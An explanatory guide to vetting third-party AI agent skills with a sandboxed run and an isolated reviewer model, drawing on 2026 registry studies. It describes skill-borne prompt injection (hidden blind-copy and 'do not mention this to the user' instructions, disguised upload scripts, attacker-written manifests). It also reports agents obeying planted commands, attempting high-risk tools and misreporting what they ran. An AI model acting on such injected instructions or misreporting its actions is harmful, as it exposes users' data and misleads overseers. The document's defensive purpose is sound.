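# Reviewing third-party agent skills with a separate, isolated model

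## What agent skills are and why a second model reviews them

An agent skill is a folder of files that adds an ability to an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services. One skill might help an agent fill in PDF forms, and another might help it book travel through a company's system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced the format in October 2025. Many other agents now support it, according to the software company Red Hat.

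Anybody can publish a skill. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 listings there in March and 68,096 in July. In June, 77.86% of the listings had no stars or comments, so a user deciding whether to install a skill usually has no sign that anybody else has looked at it.

A user who installs a stranger's skill lets that stranger's instructions and programs act through the user's own agent. One precaution is to have an agent first run the skill on test tasks in an isolated environment. A second model, which never touches the user's data, then compares what happened with a written statement of what the skill is allowed to do.

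### What a skill contains and when an agent reads it

A skill's only required file is SKILL.md. It opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose. The skill's folder may also hold scripts (small programs), reference documents, and assets such as templates.

An agent reads a skill in stages. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes them for Anthropic's Claude Code. At the start of every session, the name and description of each installed skill enter the model's context, the text it works from, and take up about a hundred tokens per skill. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens reference documents only if the instructions point to them and the task needs them. Scripts mostly stay out of the context because the agent runs them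 and reads only their output, so it can easily execute a program it has never read.

That program runs with whatever access the agent has, which is often everything the user has. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill creates no new privileges, but it lets the skill direct how the agent uses the privileges it already has. Half of the 6,309 listings they examined showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands, and 13% that it could access credentials. Most of those skills have good reasons for these abilities.

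The header can include an "allowed-tools" field, which Red Hat recommends for limiting what an agent can use. Pandey and colleagues instead interpret the field in the specification as a list of tools that the skill's author approves in advance. They note that in at least one major agent, the field only removes confirmation prompts and leaves every other tool available. If so, a user who relies on the field for protection gets fewer warnings without restricting the agent.

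### Harm in code, in instructions, and in the two together

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes two channels through which a skill can do damage, its code and its instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of both from real registries. One is a calculator skill with an innocent description and a script that gives a remote attacker control of the user's machine. Another is an email skill that needed no malicious code, because its text told the agent to blind-copy an attacker on outgoing mail and not to mention this to the user.

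*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a harder case, a PowerPoint skill. Its instructions for editing a presentation end by telling the agent to run a backup script on the finished file, which is sensible after an edit. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed server, and many legitimate scripts upload files. A reader has to consider the instructions and the script together to see that the skill sends the user's presentation to a stranger.

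Liu and colleagues found what looks like the same skill that Zhao and colleagues found, a copy of a legitimate 484-line skill with three lines added. Its title was "Full Upload Injected PPTX", which a real thief would be unlikely to choose, and the upload address in Zhao and colleagues' copy contains the name of a published method for generating attack skills. Some skills that researchers confirm as malicious may therefore be other researchers' test samples.

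Across all the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 84.2% of the individual flaws were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code. One prolific publisher strongly affects those percentages, but a scanner that inspects only code would still miss most of the flaws they found.

### How large the risk has proved

Published figures for "unsafe" skills run from a fraction of one percent to 80%, mostly because they count different things.

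Some studies count security weaknesses. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that 26.1% of 31,132 skills matched at least one vulnerability pattern. Its definition deliberately included malice, carelessness and habits that were merely risky, such as not specifying the exact version of an outside software package. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked only for honest authors' mistakes. Automated tools flagged 848 of 48,682 ClawHub skills because input from the agent seemed able to trigger arbitrary commands, and manual review confirmed 315, or 0.65% of the registry. The team tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a test harness and succeeded with 21. The study also found 1,555 skills that relied on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability, but agent input could reach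 the vulnerable function in only 47 of them.

Other studies count skills that do more than they declare. Wu, Li and Liu (2026) report the 80.0% figure in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*. It covers mismatches in both directions, including abilities that a skill declares but never uses. They attribute most mismatches to oversight. Pandey and colleagues used the header field to measure only abilities that skills failed to declare. Of 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. An incomplete declaration is a reason for a reviewer to look closer, but it is weak evidence of bad intent.

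The most careful count of confirmed malicious skills is in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, presented at USENIX Security 2026. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. They used pattern matching, helped by a language model that read the instructions, to pick out 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a container containing fake credentials and recorded its system calls, file changes and network traffic. Something suspicious happened in 762 cases. Two researchers independently examined each of these and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, 0.16% of the collection, and the registries have since removed them all.

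The 0.16% is a minimum, partly because the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run. Liu and colleagues also re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% to be attacks that needed more than one session to become visible. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, it would add about 80 attacks. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. The researchers did not count these as attacks, but the total could be much higher if many of them are.

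Counts on ClawHub are higher. An early audit, *ClawdPwned*, classified 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as likely malicious, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157, just under 1%. Other totals are weak evidence of prevalence. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills, but these are only the ones its researchers had time to check by hand, and republished copies are counted separately. A few campaigns also dominate the numbers. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills Liu and colleagues found, and 86.3% of the 703 real-world samples in *MalSkillBench* (2026) relied on the same fake-prerequisite trick. Adding or removing a single campaign can therefore change the percentage considerably. Even so, at a rate of 1%, a registry of ClawHub's size would contain nearly 700 malicious skills.

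A scanner's flag does not establish that a skill is malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanners on three marketplaces marked 46.8%, 23% and 6% of skills as suspicious. It then compared 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and code repository with the surrounding project's documentation and code, and only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That check would also clear a malicious skill if the attacker had built a plausible project around it, so it is probably too lenient. Flags from *MalSkills* (2026) held up better, with manual review confirming 400 of the 620 it produced across seven registries. But Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's own three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all examined, which leaves users little basis for judging those skills.

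### Why the agent should not vet its own skills

If a user asks an agent whether a skill is safe before the agent uses it, the agent has to read the skill to answer, which exposes it to any malicious instructions inside. This attack is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it to make the model follow the attacker instead of its user or operator. Database software can keep data strictly separate from commands, but Red Hat points out that language model prompts have no comparable control. Staged loading slightly increases the risk, because the skill's description is already in the agent's context when the user asks the question.

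Liu and colleagues note that a developer who read "do NOT ask user permission" in a manual would become suspicious, whereas an agent that follows instructions may simply comply. Li and colleagues tested something similar by planting commands in material that an agent handled while using 200 flagged skills, and the agent executed the planted command with 48.5% of the skills. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the mechanism is the same. An agent in the middle of a task can also find an innocent explanation for most requests, since fetching a password can look like part of setting up a login.

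Hostile text can mislead a second model too, but an isolated reviewer can't access the user's files, passwords and open accounts as the agent can, so its mistake is limited to a wrong verdict. The reviewer can also work from evidence that the agent did not write. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) keeps an agent's statements about a test run separate from the system's records of it, because an agent may report that it skipped a command when the records show otherwise.

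### The review from start to finish

The whole arrangement has six steps. The PowerPoint skill serves as the example.

1. Someone writes a behavioural contract, a checkable statement of what the skill may do, must do and must not do, and under what conditions. This skill may read and change the presentation that the user names. It must not send the file anywhere.
2. The operator of the review chooses evaluation actions. Each consists of a user request, a prepared environment and limits on the run. Here at least one request has to involve editing an existing presentation, because the backup step appears only in that part of the instructions. A test that asked for a new presentation would see nothing wrong.
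3. An execution agent carries out each request with the skill loaded. It works inside a sandbox, a disposable and restricted computing environment from which the skill cannot reach real data or systems. The presentation is a dummy, and any passwords lying about are decoys.
4. Monitoring software records a trace of the run: messages, tool calls, files read and written, processes, and network requests, including those that the sandbox blocked.
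5. The reviewer model, which took no part in the task, judges the trace against the contract. The attempted upload is a breach, whatever the script's name suggests.
6. The user or organisation decides whether to enable the skill. The verdict informs that decision, and so does how much the agent would have at stake.

Existing systems cover parts of this sequence. Pandey and colleagues come close to covering all of it. One model reads the whole skill, the skill is run in a sandbox, and if the set-up includes a judge, a different model assesses the trace. But they score each skill on general scales of threat and exposure and don't write a contract for it. Liu and colleagues left the final judgement to people.

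Steps three to five make up a dynamic review, which judges a skill by what happens when an agent runs it. A static review examines only the files. It can cover every line, including code that would run only on a certain date, but it often can't distinguish harmful uses of an ability from legitimate ones. For example, a script that reads stored settings may be configuring itself or stealing a password. This ambiguity is largely why Liu and colleagues' 4,287 suspicious candidates shrank to 157. Dynamic review resolves many such doubts by observation, but it covers only the behavior that the chosen tasks trigger. *The Devil Wears Markdown* states that a run without visible harm does not establish that a skill is harmless. Using both methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses.

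Testing whether a skill is useful can look much like reviewing whether it is safe. Destefanis recommends running representative tasks first without the skill and then with it, and comparing how often the agent succeeds over several runs. This comparison doesn't show whether the skill is safe. The PowerPoint skill could produce well-made slides every time while uploading every file it edited, and a skill that ruins the slides might still be safe to install.

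### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Three measures describe how well a review separates malicious skills from harmless ones. The counts below come from Wu and colleagues' test of a static method on 906 skills. Most of the malicious skills were attacks generated for testing.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 375 | 29 | 404 |
| Harmless skills | 11 | 491 | 502 |

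The review flagged 375 of the 404 malicious skills, a detection rate (also known as recall) of 92.8%. It also flagged 11 of the 502 harmless skills, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Of the 386 skills it flagged, 375 were malicious, a precision of 97.2%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious, which was nearly half in this test set. Suppose the same method, with the same detection and false positive rates, reviewed 100,000 skills of which 0.16% were malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. It would catch about 148 of the 160 malicious skills and raise about 2,190 false alarms, so precision would drop to about 6%. Someone would have to check roughly fifteen harmless skills for every malicious one flagged.

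## Writing down what a skill may do

Skills don't come with a contract that states what they may do, so someone has to write one before a reviewer can compare a run with it. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. It has no field for things the skill must not do, and its only field about permissions, "allowed-tools", is experimental. A contract from the wrong author can be worse than none, because it can authorise an attack.

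### What makes a contract checkable

A checkable contract specifies in advance when the skill may start, what it may and may not touch, which results are acceptable, how much time and money a run may use, and how to grade the record of the run. A rule such as "handle invoices safely" is no use to a reviewer, because two people could watch the same run and disagree about whether the skill had followed it.

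The idea comes from Design by Contract, an approach to ordinary software that Bertrand Meyer set out in the 1980s. A piece of code has preconditions that must hold before it runs, postconditions that must hold afterwards, and invariants that must hold throughout. Each is either true or false. This works well for code that always gives the same output for the same input, but an agent may take a different route every time, and several routes may be fine. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, February 2026) adapted the approach to agents, combining preconditions and invariants with governance policies, recovery steps and a probabilistic definition of compliance.

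Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives a contract five parts, written b = (C, I, A, V, G):

- C is the context: who is asking, what authority they have, and what evidence the agent must hold before it acts.
- I is the input, the request or event that starts the task.
- A is the set of acceptable outcomes. Any member of the set will do, and declining the task or passing it to a person can be a member.
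- V is the verdict, a procedure for grading the run.
- G is the operating envelope: limits on time, tool calls and cost, together with absolute security prohibitions.

Song wrote this for companies that build their own agents, but it also suits vetting strangers' skills because the contract covers only behavior that an observer can see. Each rule has a permanent number, so a reviewer can cite the exact rule that a run broke. Each rule also needs at least one test situation and one automated check, which makes it obvious when nothing checks a prohibition.

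Programs check whatever has a definite answer, such as whether a file changed or a total adds up, and a model grades the rest against a written rubric. A run passes only if it passes both parts. A grader may also return "indeterminate", which counts as a failure if the rule is a safety rule. Song wants programs to check every safety rule, since model graders vary from run to run and have biases.

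*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) illustrates the same boundary with rules for websites. A program can enforce "you must not click on the 'Post' button" by watching for the click. "You must not impersonate an admin" covers many possible actions, so a person or a model has to interpret the rule. The review becomes more reliable when a contract's author can replace a rule that needs interpretation with one or two that a program can enforce.

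The contract needs a separate rule for missing evidence. In one of Song's examples, a program divides electrical load between two data centres. When the record for one centre is missing, the program treats that centre's capacity as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. A skill reviewer can make the same mistake with an empty network log, which may mean that the skill sent nothing or that the monitor wasn't running. The contract should therefore let a run pass only if there is proof that the monitor was working.

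Since agents behave differently from run to run, the contract must also specify the number of runs. Song requires safety rules to hold in every one of three to five repeats. For quality rules, it might be enough for 95% of test cases to pass all their repeats. Five clean runs are only modest evidence of safety, because a skill that misbehaved at random in 10% of runs would pass all five 59% of the time.

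Nobody has yet shown that contracts of this form improve reviews. Song's two case studies show only that the form is coherent. The first is the data-centre program, which contains no language model, and the second uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Readers who find the form too elaborate could start from *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a working system for coding agents and reduces a skill's contract to six questions: when it applies, what the agent must read first, which tools it may use, what it may and may not change, what evidence proves success, and when it must stop.

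### A contract for a skill that renames invoices

Suppose a stranger publishes a skill for organizing scanned invoices. The user gives it a folder of PDFs with names like scan0047.pdf, and the skill renames each file using the date, supplier and invoice number. Its contract could have six clauses.

| | Clause | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The skill acts only after the user has asked it to rename invoices and has named one folder. | A model, from the request |
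| 2 | It may list, read and rename PDF files in that folder. It must leave their contents alone, and must not open or change any of the user's other files. | A program, from the file log and a comparison of the files before and after |
| 3 | It must not contact any outside address or read any password, key or login token. | A program, from the network and file logs |
| 4 | Each new name gives the date, supplier and number on the invoice. If one of these is missing or illegible, the file keeps its old name. | A model, or a program if the test invoices have known answers |
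| 5 | The closing message tells the user accurately which files have new names and which do not. | A model, from the message and the file log |
| 6 | A run takes no more than five minutes and 100 tool calls. | A program, from the trace |

A run fails if it breaks clause 2 or 3 even once, or if either log is missing. In Song's scheme, clause 1 covers the context and input, clauses 4 and 5 describe acceptable outcomes, and the remaining clauses belong to the operating envelope. The right-hand column and the rule for failing a run make up the verdict.

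Even the clauses that a program can check need careful wording. The agent usually reaches its own language model over the internet, so the monitor has to separate that traffic from the skill's, or every run will break clause 3. Clause 2 protects the user's files instead of all files because a Python script opens dozens of library files when it starts. A program can check clause 4 without a model if whoever prepares the test puts known dates and suppliers on the dummy invoices, because the program can then compare the names.

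This effort means the skill's author can't dispute the result. If a script uploaded each invoice as a "backup", the network log would show a breach of clause 3, regardless of any explanation in SKILL.md.

A fixed list of permissions works here because the skill does one job. Often the right answer depends on the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe a skill that analyses code repositories and sends its report to a server. If the user asked for the report to go there, sending it is part of the task. If the user asked only for a local summary of risky changes, it is excessive. They call a sensitive action *a* over-privileged under a request *p* if

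¬Auth(*a*, *p*) ∨ Unnec(*a*, *p*),

meaning that the request does not authorise the action or that the task does not need it. To find out whether the task needs an action, they remove it and run the task again. If the run still does what the user asked, the action was unnecessary. By this standard, 6,590 of the 68,312 skills they examined (9.6%) took at least one excessive action. A contract for a skill with several uses therefore needs separate permissions for each kind of request.

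### If the developer writes the contract

The skill's developer knows what the skill is for, and if the developer writes the contract, nobody else has to. But developers can be careless, and some lie. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a skill's code goes beyond its developer's account of it. The study treated the whole of SKILL.md as that account and checked 4,556 skills that contain code for sensitive operations or movements of data that the text didn't cover. Human reviewers confirmed such a gap in 9.4% of the skills. In another 24.3%, the text was only vaguer than the code. For example, it might mention a summary report without naming the file that the script writes. A contract can safely leave out that sort of detail, as long as it covers each kind of access.

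An honest developer can put the contract in the skill itself. Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, proposes 14 headings for SKILL.md, including permissions, points that need human approval, and evidence requirements. Liu rewrote eight public skills in this form, and six models then attempted 48 synthetic tasks with both versions. In grading by two judge models, the critical error rate fell from 8.3% with the originals to 1.3% with the rewrites.

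That comparison can't separate the effect of the headings from the effect of any extra guidance the rewrite added. An earlier experiment by Liu included a version with similar information but no contract headings. Compared with that version, the contract raised average scores slightly for six of eight models and lowered them slightly for the other two. Writing the rules down probably accounts for most of the improvement, and the headings mainly help a reviewer or a program find the rules.

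Rules in a skill's text also depend on the agent's cooperation. Liu gave eight models simulated tools, some of them high-risk, and pressured the models to use them. The models tried high-risk tools 42 times in total with no skill loaded, six times with the contractual skills, and four times with minimal skills that lacked the contract headings. Claude Opus 4.7 made more attempts with the contractual skills (four) than with no skill (two). The simulated tools rejected every attempt, so no harm would have followed, but the contract did not cause the rejections. *Loop Engineering* acknowledges a similar gap in its own system, where nothing beneath the agent enforces some of the prohibitions.

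### How an attacker's contract can permit the attack

A dishonest developer can even write a contract that permits the attack. The invoice skill's author could state that the skill "confirms supplier details with an online service", list network access among its permissions, and have the skill send every invoice to a server the author controls. A reviewer model that compared the trace with this contract would find no violation.

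*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a sandbox that confines a skill to the capabilities declared in its manifest, a file listing what it needs. Each action *a* requires a minimum capability, req(*a*), and the sandbox allows the action only if the skill's declared set, Cap_D(*s*), covers it. This stops a skill from doing anything it didn't declare. But the attacker writes the manifest, so even a strict sandbox will give a malicious skill network access if the manifest declares it.

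According to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, naming a capability in a skill's instructions doesn't give the agent permission to use it, but the software around the agent may consider the skill's declarations when it decides on permissions. In an example from Claude Code's documentation, a skill's header lists three commands for the version-control program git. If the host's policy honours the list, those commands need no further approval during the turn in which the user invokes the skill.

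The host, the person or organisation whose agent will run the skill, therefore has to set some prohibitions, and nothing in the skill should be able to relax them. For example, a host might forbid uploads to unapproved addresses and all access to stored passwords. Clause 3 of the invoice contract is such a rule, and the host could reuse it for every skill that has no reason to go online.

Agents can already hold such rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains how an organisation can distribute permission settings for Claude Code to all its developers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks rules that deny an action before rules that ask the user for approval. A rule about one tool may still leave another route open. When Xia and colleagues applied their design to two agents, they found that shell commands could bypass rules that covered only the file tools. It is therefore safer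 to prohibit reading a file by any means than to prohibit only a particular tool from reading it.

### If the host or a model writes it

A host can write the whole contract itself, though this takes some work. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillGuard* for skills from a public collection of attacks. Two of them read each SKILL.md, ran the skill if they needed to, and independently selected permissions from a fixed list, averaging 7.4 per skill. Their choices matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1).

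Their software combined these permissions with default rules for the workspace and blocked actions that fell outside them. Across three agents, it reduced the success rate of attacks disguised as ordinary steps from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of blatant attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. Pan and colleagues conclude that certain high-risk permissions are too broad and need lists of approved targets. For example, a skill with general permission to post to the web can post a stolen file as easily as a legitimate one. The test also approved every declared permission automatically, while a real user might have refused a few.

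Tight permissions can also make legitimate tasks fail. Codex CLI's success rate on these tasks dropped from 98% to 78%, while the other two agents did as well as before.

Pan and colleagues wrote the permissions from copies of the skills without the attacks. A real host examining a stranger's skill has only the published copy. If that copy includes a "backup" step, a hurried reviewer may list network access as something the skill needs.

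The last option is to have a model infer the contract from the skill's description. *SkillScope* takes a similar approach, building a profile of each skill's purpose from its metadata and looking for actions that don't fit. This takes little enough effort to use on a whole registry, but the inferred contract repeats any errors in the description, and Wu, Wang and colleagues assume that a malicious publisher may misstate the skill's purpose.

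Many skills also give a model little information from which to infer a contract. Pan and colleagues searched 1,260 skills for explicit instructions to act on a resource, such as a file or a website, and found none in 476 of them. Even people disagree about what a description declares. In a study by He and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled the same 120 skills. When they used 11 broad categories, their labels matched exactly for 90% of the skills, but this fell to 78% with more detailed labels. A detailed contract inferred from loose prose will contain a lot of guesswork.

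It is probably most sensible for a model to draft the contract and for the host to correct it and add its own prohibitions. The model could work from the user's purpose and the skill's short description, before it has seen the instructions or scripts, so that it has less opportunity to list an attack as a permitted feature.

### Comparing a skill's declarations with its contents

Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) checks a skill's files against the developer's declaration. Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, a different team from *SkillScope*'s, describe every skill with the same list of 29 capabilities.

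| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Network (4) | web requests, other outgoing connections, incoming connections, downloading and running a program |
| Files (7) | reading project files, sensitive files or the home folder; writing ordinary or sensitive files; listing; deleting |
| Running programs (4) | starting a program, directly or through a shell; running text as code, in two variants |
| Environment (3) | reading particular settings, sensitive settings, or settings in bulk |
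| Encoding (3) | base64 (a way of writing data as plain text), cryptography, compression |
| Credentials (3) | reading, creating or transmitting them |
| Instructions (5) | overriding the agent's instructions, concealment, changing its identity, acting silently, telling it to send data out |

For each skill, D is the set of capabilities that its metadata declares, and A is the set found in its code and instructions. A\D contains the capabilities that the skill has but doesn't declare, and D\A contains those it declares but doesn't use. If the invoice skill declared that it reads, writes and deletes files, but its contents showed reading, writing and web requests, A\D would contain web requests and D\A would contain deletion. The undeclared web requests are the more urgent problem. Declaring deletion without using it does no damage by itself, but a host that grants permissions from declarations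 would give the skill more power than it needs.

Set D comes from a parser, which reads the structured fields in the header and manifest files, and a model, which reads the descriptive prose. Set A comes from code analysers, which examine the scripts, and a model, which reads the instructions. The Python analyser can follow data between functions, for instance from a password file through an encoding step to a web request. The analysers for JavaScript and shell scripts only match patterns within single files, so they miss data theft that spans more than one file.

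Models sometimes report capabilities that a skill doesn't have. BIV therefore discards any claim that lacks a matching quotation from the skill, which removed 5.7% of claims. It also rejects answers that just repeat the list of categories, and high-risk claims with no relevant keyword nearby.

### What BIV found on ClawHub

Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found 250,706 mismatches, of which 135,187 were undeclared capabilities. The widely quoted 80.0% is the share of skills with at least one mismatch that fitted into a cluster of similar cases. Including unclustered mismatches and counting skills with the same name separately raises the share to 91.0%. Mismatches are so common that finding one is very little help in judging a particular skill.

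He and colleagues' figure of 9.4% is so much lower partly because they counted the instructions in SKILL.md as part of the declaration, whereas BIV counts them as behavior. If the instructions openly tell the agent to upload a file but the metadata doesn't mention it, He and colleagues would treat the upload as disclosed and BIV would report it as undeclared. BIV also counts unused declarations, and the two teams sampled different registries.

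Wu and colleagues classified 163,754 of the mismatches to estimate why they arose. Fifteen fixed rules classified just under half, and Claude Opus 4.6 classified the rest. Together they attributed 81.1% to oversight, including some ambiguous cases, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Faulty documentation was the largest single category, at 38.2%.

These registry figures come from a classifier, and nobody confirmed the intentions behind the mismatches. Some of the classification rules nearly predetermine the result. One labels any instruction-level capability as hijacking, which helps explain why 96% of the undeclared capabilities in that group were classified as adversarial. Another labels a credential combined with outgoing network access as credential theft. Many legitimate skills use a key to log in to an online service, and BIV doesn't record where a request goes, so a skill whose developer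 forgot to declare the key could easily be labeled as credential theft.

The classifier marked 8.8% of the skills as malicious, about nine times the share that Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub, which is another reason for doubt.

The evidence for BIV's capability findings is better. Two people examined 150 mismatches to judge whether the recorded evidence supported the claim that the skill had the capability. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and 87.7% to 97.5% of those claims were supported, depending on how disputed cases are settled. Two outside models upheld only 61.1% of the capability claims in a separate sample of 69 skills. Neither check covered the labels for intent.

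### BIV as a detector of malicious skills

Wu and colleagues also tested whether BIV's findings help a model recognise malicious skills. Claude Opus 4.6 receives the skill's files and the findings, then labels the skill safe or malicious. A fixed rule can then change a "safe" label to "malicious", but never the reverse.

The rule assigns each skill a risk level. The level is critical if the code downloads something and then saves or runs it, encodes data and sends it out, sends environment settings in bulk, or runs text that arrives over the network as code. Otherwise, the level depends on the most serious undeclared capability or suspicious combination. Instructions alone can't raise it above medium unless there are at least two indicators. If the level is high or critical, the skill counts as malicious whatever the judge decided.

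One real skill shows why this is useful. It edits presentations and declares only file access, but one line of a long script decodes and runs a hidden command that gives a remote machine control of the user's computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both labelled the skill safe, and Sonnet explained that it needed to run code and decode text to do its work. The code analyser had found both capabilities and the skill had declared neither, so the rule changed the verdict to malicious regardless of Sonnet's explanation.

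The conditions for a critical rating also work much like host prohibitions, because they don't depend on what the developer declared. This partly protects BIV against an attacker who openly declares everything. But *Trust No Skill*, an account of BIV by Palo Alto Networks' own research group, Unit 42, concedes that an attacker who has read the paper could write descriptions that confuse the judge.

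On the test set of 906 skills, BIV achieved an F1 score of 0.949. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are. The same model scored 0.812 when it read the files without BIV's findings. The two methods disagreed about 109 skills, and BIV was right about 99 of them. BIV raised 11 false alarms, compared with three for the model alone, but that seems acceptable given the attacks it caught.

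Most of that success came from artificial attacks. BIV caught 347 of the 360 that Wu and colleagues generated with published methods, but only 28 of the 44 real malicious skills (64%). With so few real samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a half and three quarters. The model alone caught 14 of the 44. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised BIV's count to 38, though each judge had only one run.

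Wu and colleagues could retrieve only 56 of the 157 real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. They left out 12 of those as possibly mislabeled, because neither a test run nor a reading of the files had turned up anything malicious.

BIV is also entirely static, so it can miss code that a script disguises or assembles while running, and it can't examine a program the script fetches from elsewhere. Its 29 capabilities aren't specific enough for most of the invoice contract. They include writing to files, but they don't distinguish the folder the user named from the one next to it, or cover whether the new names match the invoices. BIV could find an undeclared web request in the script before anybody ran it. But an agent has to run the skill before anyone can tell whether it stays in the right folder, names the files correctly and reports honestly on what it did.

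## Choosing and running the evaluation actions

A review's findings depend heavily on which evaluation actions the operator chooses. For example, if the invoice skill uploaded files only after finding saved passwords nearby, running it in a test folder containing only invoices would produce a trace with nothing suspicious in it.

Even a careful reader of the skill still needs to run it, because agents rarely do exactly what the instructions say. In an experiment in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 followed 40 skills and issued 93 commands. Only three matched a command in the skill's text word for word. Another 56 did the same kind of thing as a command in the text but took a different form, and 34 were of a kind the text didn't contain.

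### Why one set of tasks does not suit every skill

*SkillAudit* (2026) argues that fixed test suites work only for skills whose purpose happens to match the tasks. Writing twenty or so everyday tasks and running every skill through them would take the least work, but most of those tasks would have nothing to do with invoices, so the agent would not load the invoice skill for them.

Even a task that matches the skill's purpose may not reveal the harm. Asking the PowerPoint skill for a new presentation, for example, would not reveal it. With other skills, the harm depends on which files are in the folder. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a file organiser with a rule that selects files ending in .json and sends them away for "review". Testing it on a folder that contains auth.json, a file of login details, would reveal the harm, while a folder of holiday photographs would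 not. Harm can also depend on the agent's memory, if the skill acts on something saved in an earlier session.

An experiment in *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) suggests that generic tasks miss most malicious skills. The system normally reads a skill's files first and aims its tasks at whatever looks suspicious. On two benchmarks, it detected 96% and 95% of the malicious skills this way, but only 8% and 4% when the files didn't guide its tasks. Most results in this part of the study differ by multiples of four percentage points, which suggests samples of about 25 malicious skills, so the 8% and 4% may represent only two skills and one. Even with samples that small, the drop is far too large to be chance.

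Pandey and colleagues saw a similar gap on real marketplaces. Half of the skills they examined could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox, where most skills ran just once. One family of skills included a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. None of the skills' other files mentioned the script, so no test run started it.

### From a contract to a set of requests

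The operator can start with the contract and, for each clause, work out what request and environment would give the skill a chance to break it. The invoice contract might lead to five evaluation actions.

| Request | Prepared environment | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Rename the invoices in the March folder." | Ten dummy invoices with known answers, one of them illegible | Correct names, an honest closing message, limits on time and tool calls |
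| The same request | The same folder, with a decoy password file and a second folder of invoices beside it | Whether the skill touches files or passwords it doesn't need |
| "Rename my invoices." | Two folders of invoices | Whether the agent asks which folder the user means |
| "Which supplier charged me most in March?" | The dummy invoices | Whether the files keep their names |
| "Write a birthday message for my sister." | The dummy invoices | Whether the skill stays out of an unrelated task |

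Five is in line with the three to five test queries per skill that Anthropic advises organisations to require. It is still a small number, and repeating the same five will not expose a trigger that none of them sets off.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to vary the requests, developed at the chip company NVIDIA. The system can draft four kinds of request for each skill. For a skill that manages code with the program git, an explicit request names the skill ("use git-skill to pull latest"), while an implicit one only describes the job ("sync my repo with origin"). A contextual request includes the same job among background details about an upcoming release, and a negative control asks for something the skill shouldn't handle, such as the capital of France. The negative control matters for safety as well as convenience,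 because a skill that loads when it shouldn't adds its instructions to sessions where the user didn't want them.

Each request comes with a plain-language list of expected behaviors, such as the agent asking the user to confirm before it does something destructive. A model checks the trace for each behavior and outputs yes or no. If the list has no safety rule, the system adds one against leaking secrets, running destructive commands and leaving the workspace.

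NVIDIA built this system mainly to test whether skills help an agent, and it encourages a skill's author to write the tests. The author's wishes override any generated test that conflicts with them. That makes sense among colleagues, but a dishonest stranger could supply only requests on which the skill behaves well. The system can also refine a test by copying the tool calls from an earlier run into the list of expected behaviors. If a malicious skill uploads something in the first run, that upload could become an expected behavior in the second. A host vetting strangers' skills should write its own tests and finalize the expected behaviors before the first run.

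Evidence from ordinary software suggests that the quality of the contract greatly affects how well the tests find bugs. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), AI agents wrote a specification of some code and then wrote tests from it. The tests found a bug in 54.9% of cases when the specification included the rule it violated, and in 19.4% when the rule was missing. Some bugs are probably easier both to describe and to catch, so the specification may not explain the whole difference. It still seems unwise to expect tests to make up for a clause missing from the contract.

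### AgentTrust and the weather agent

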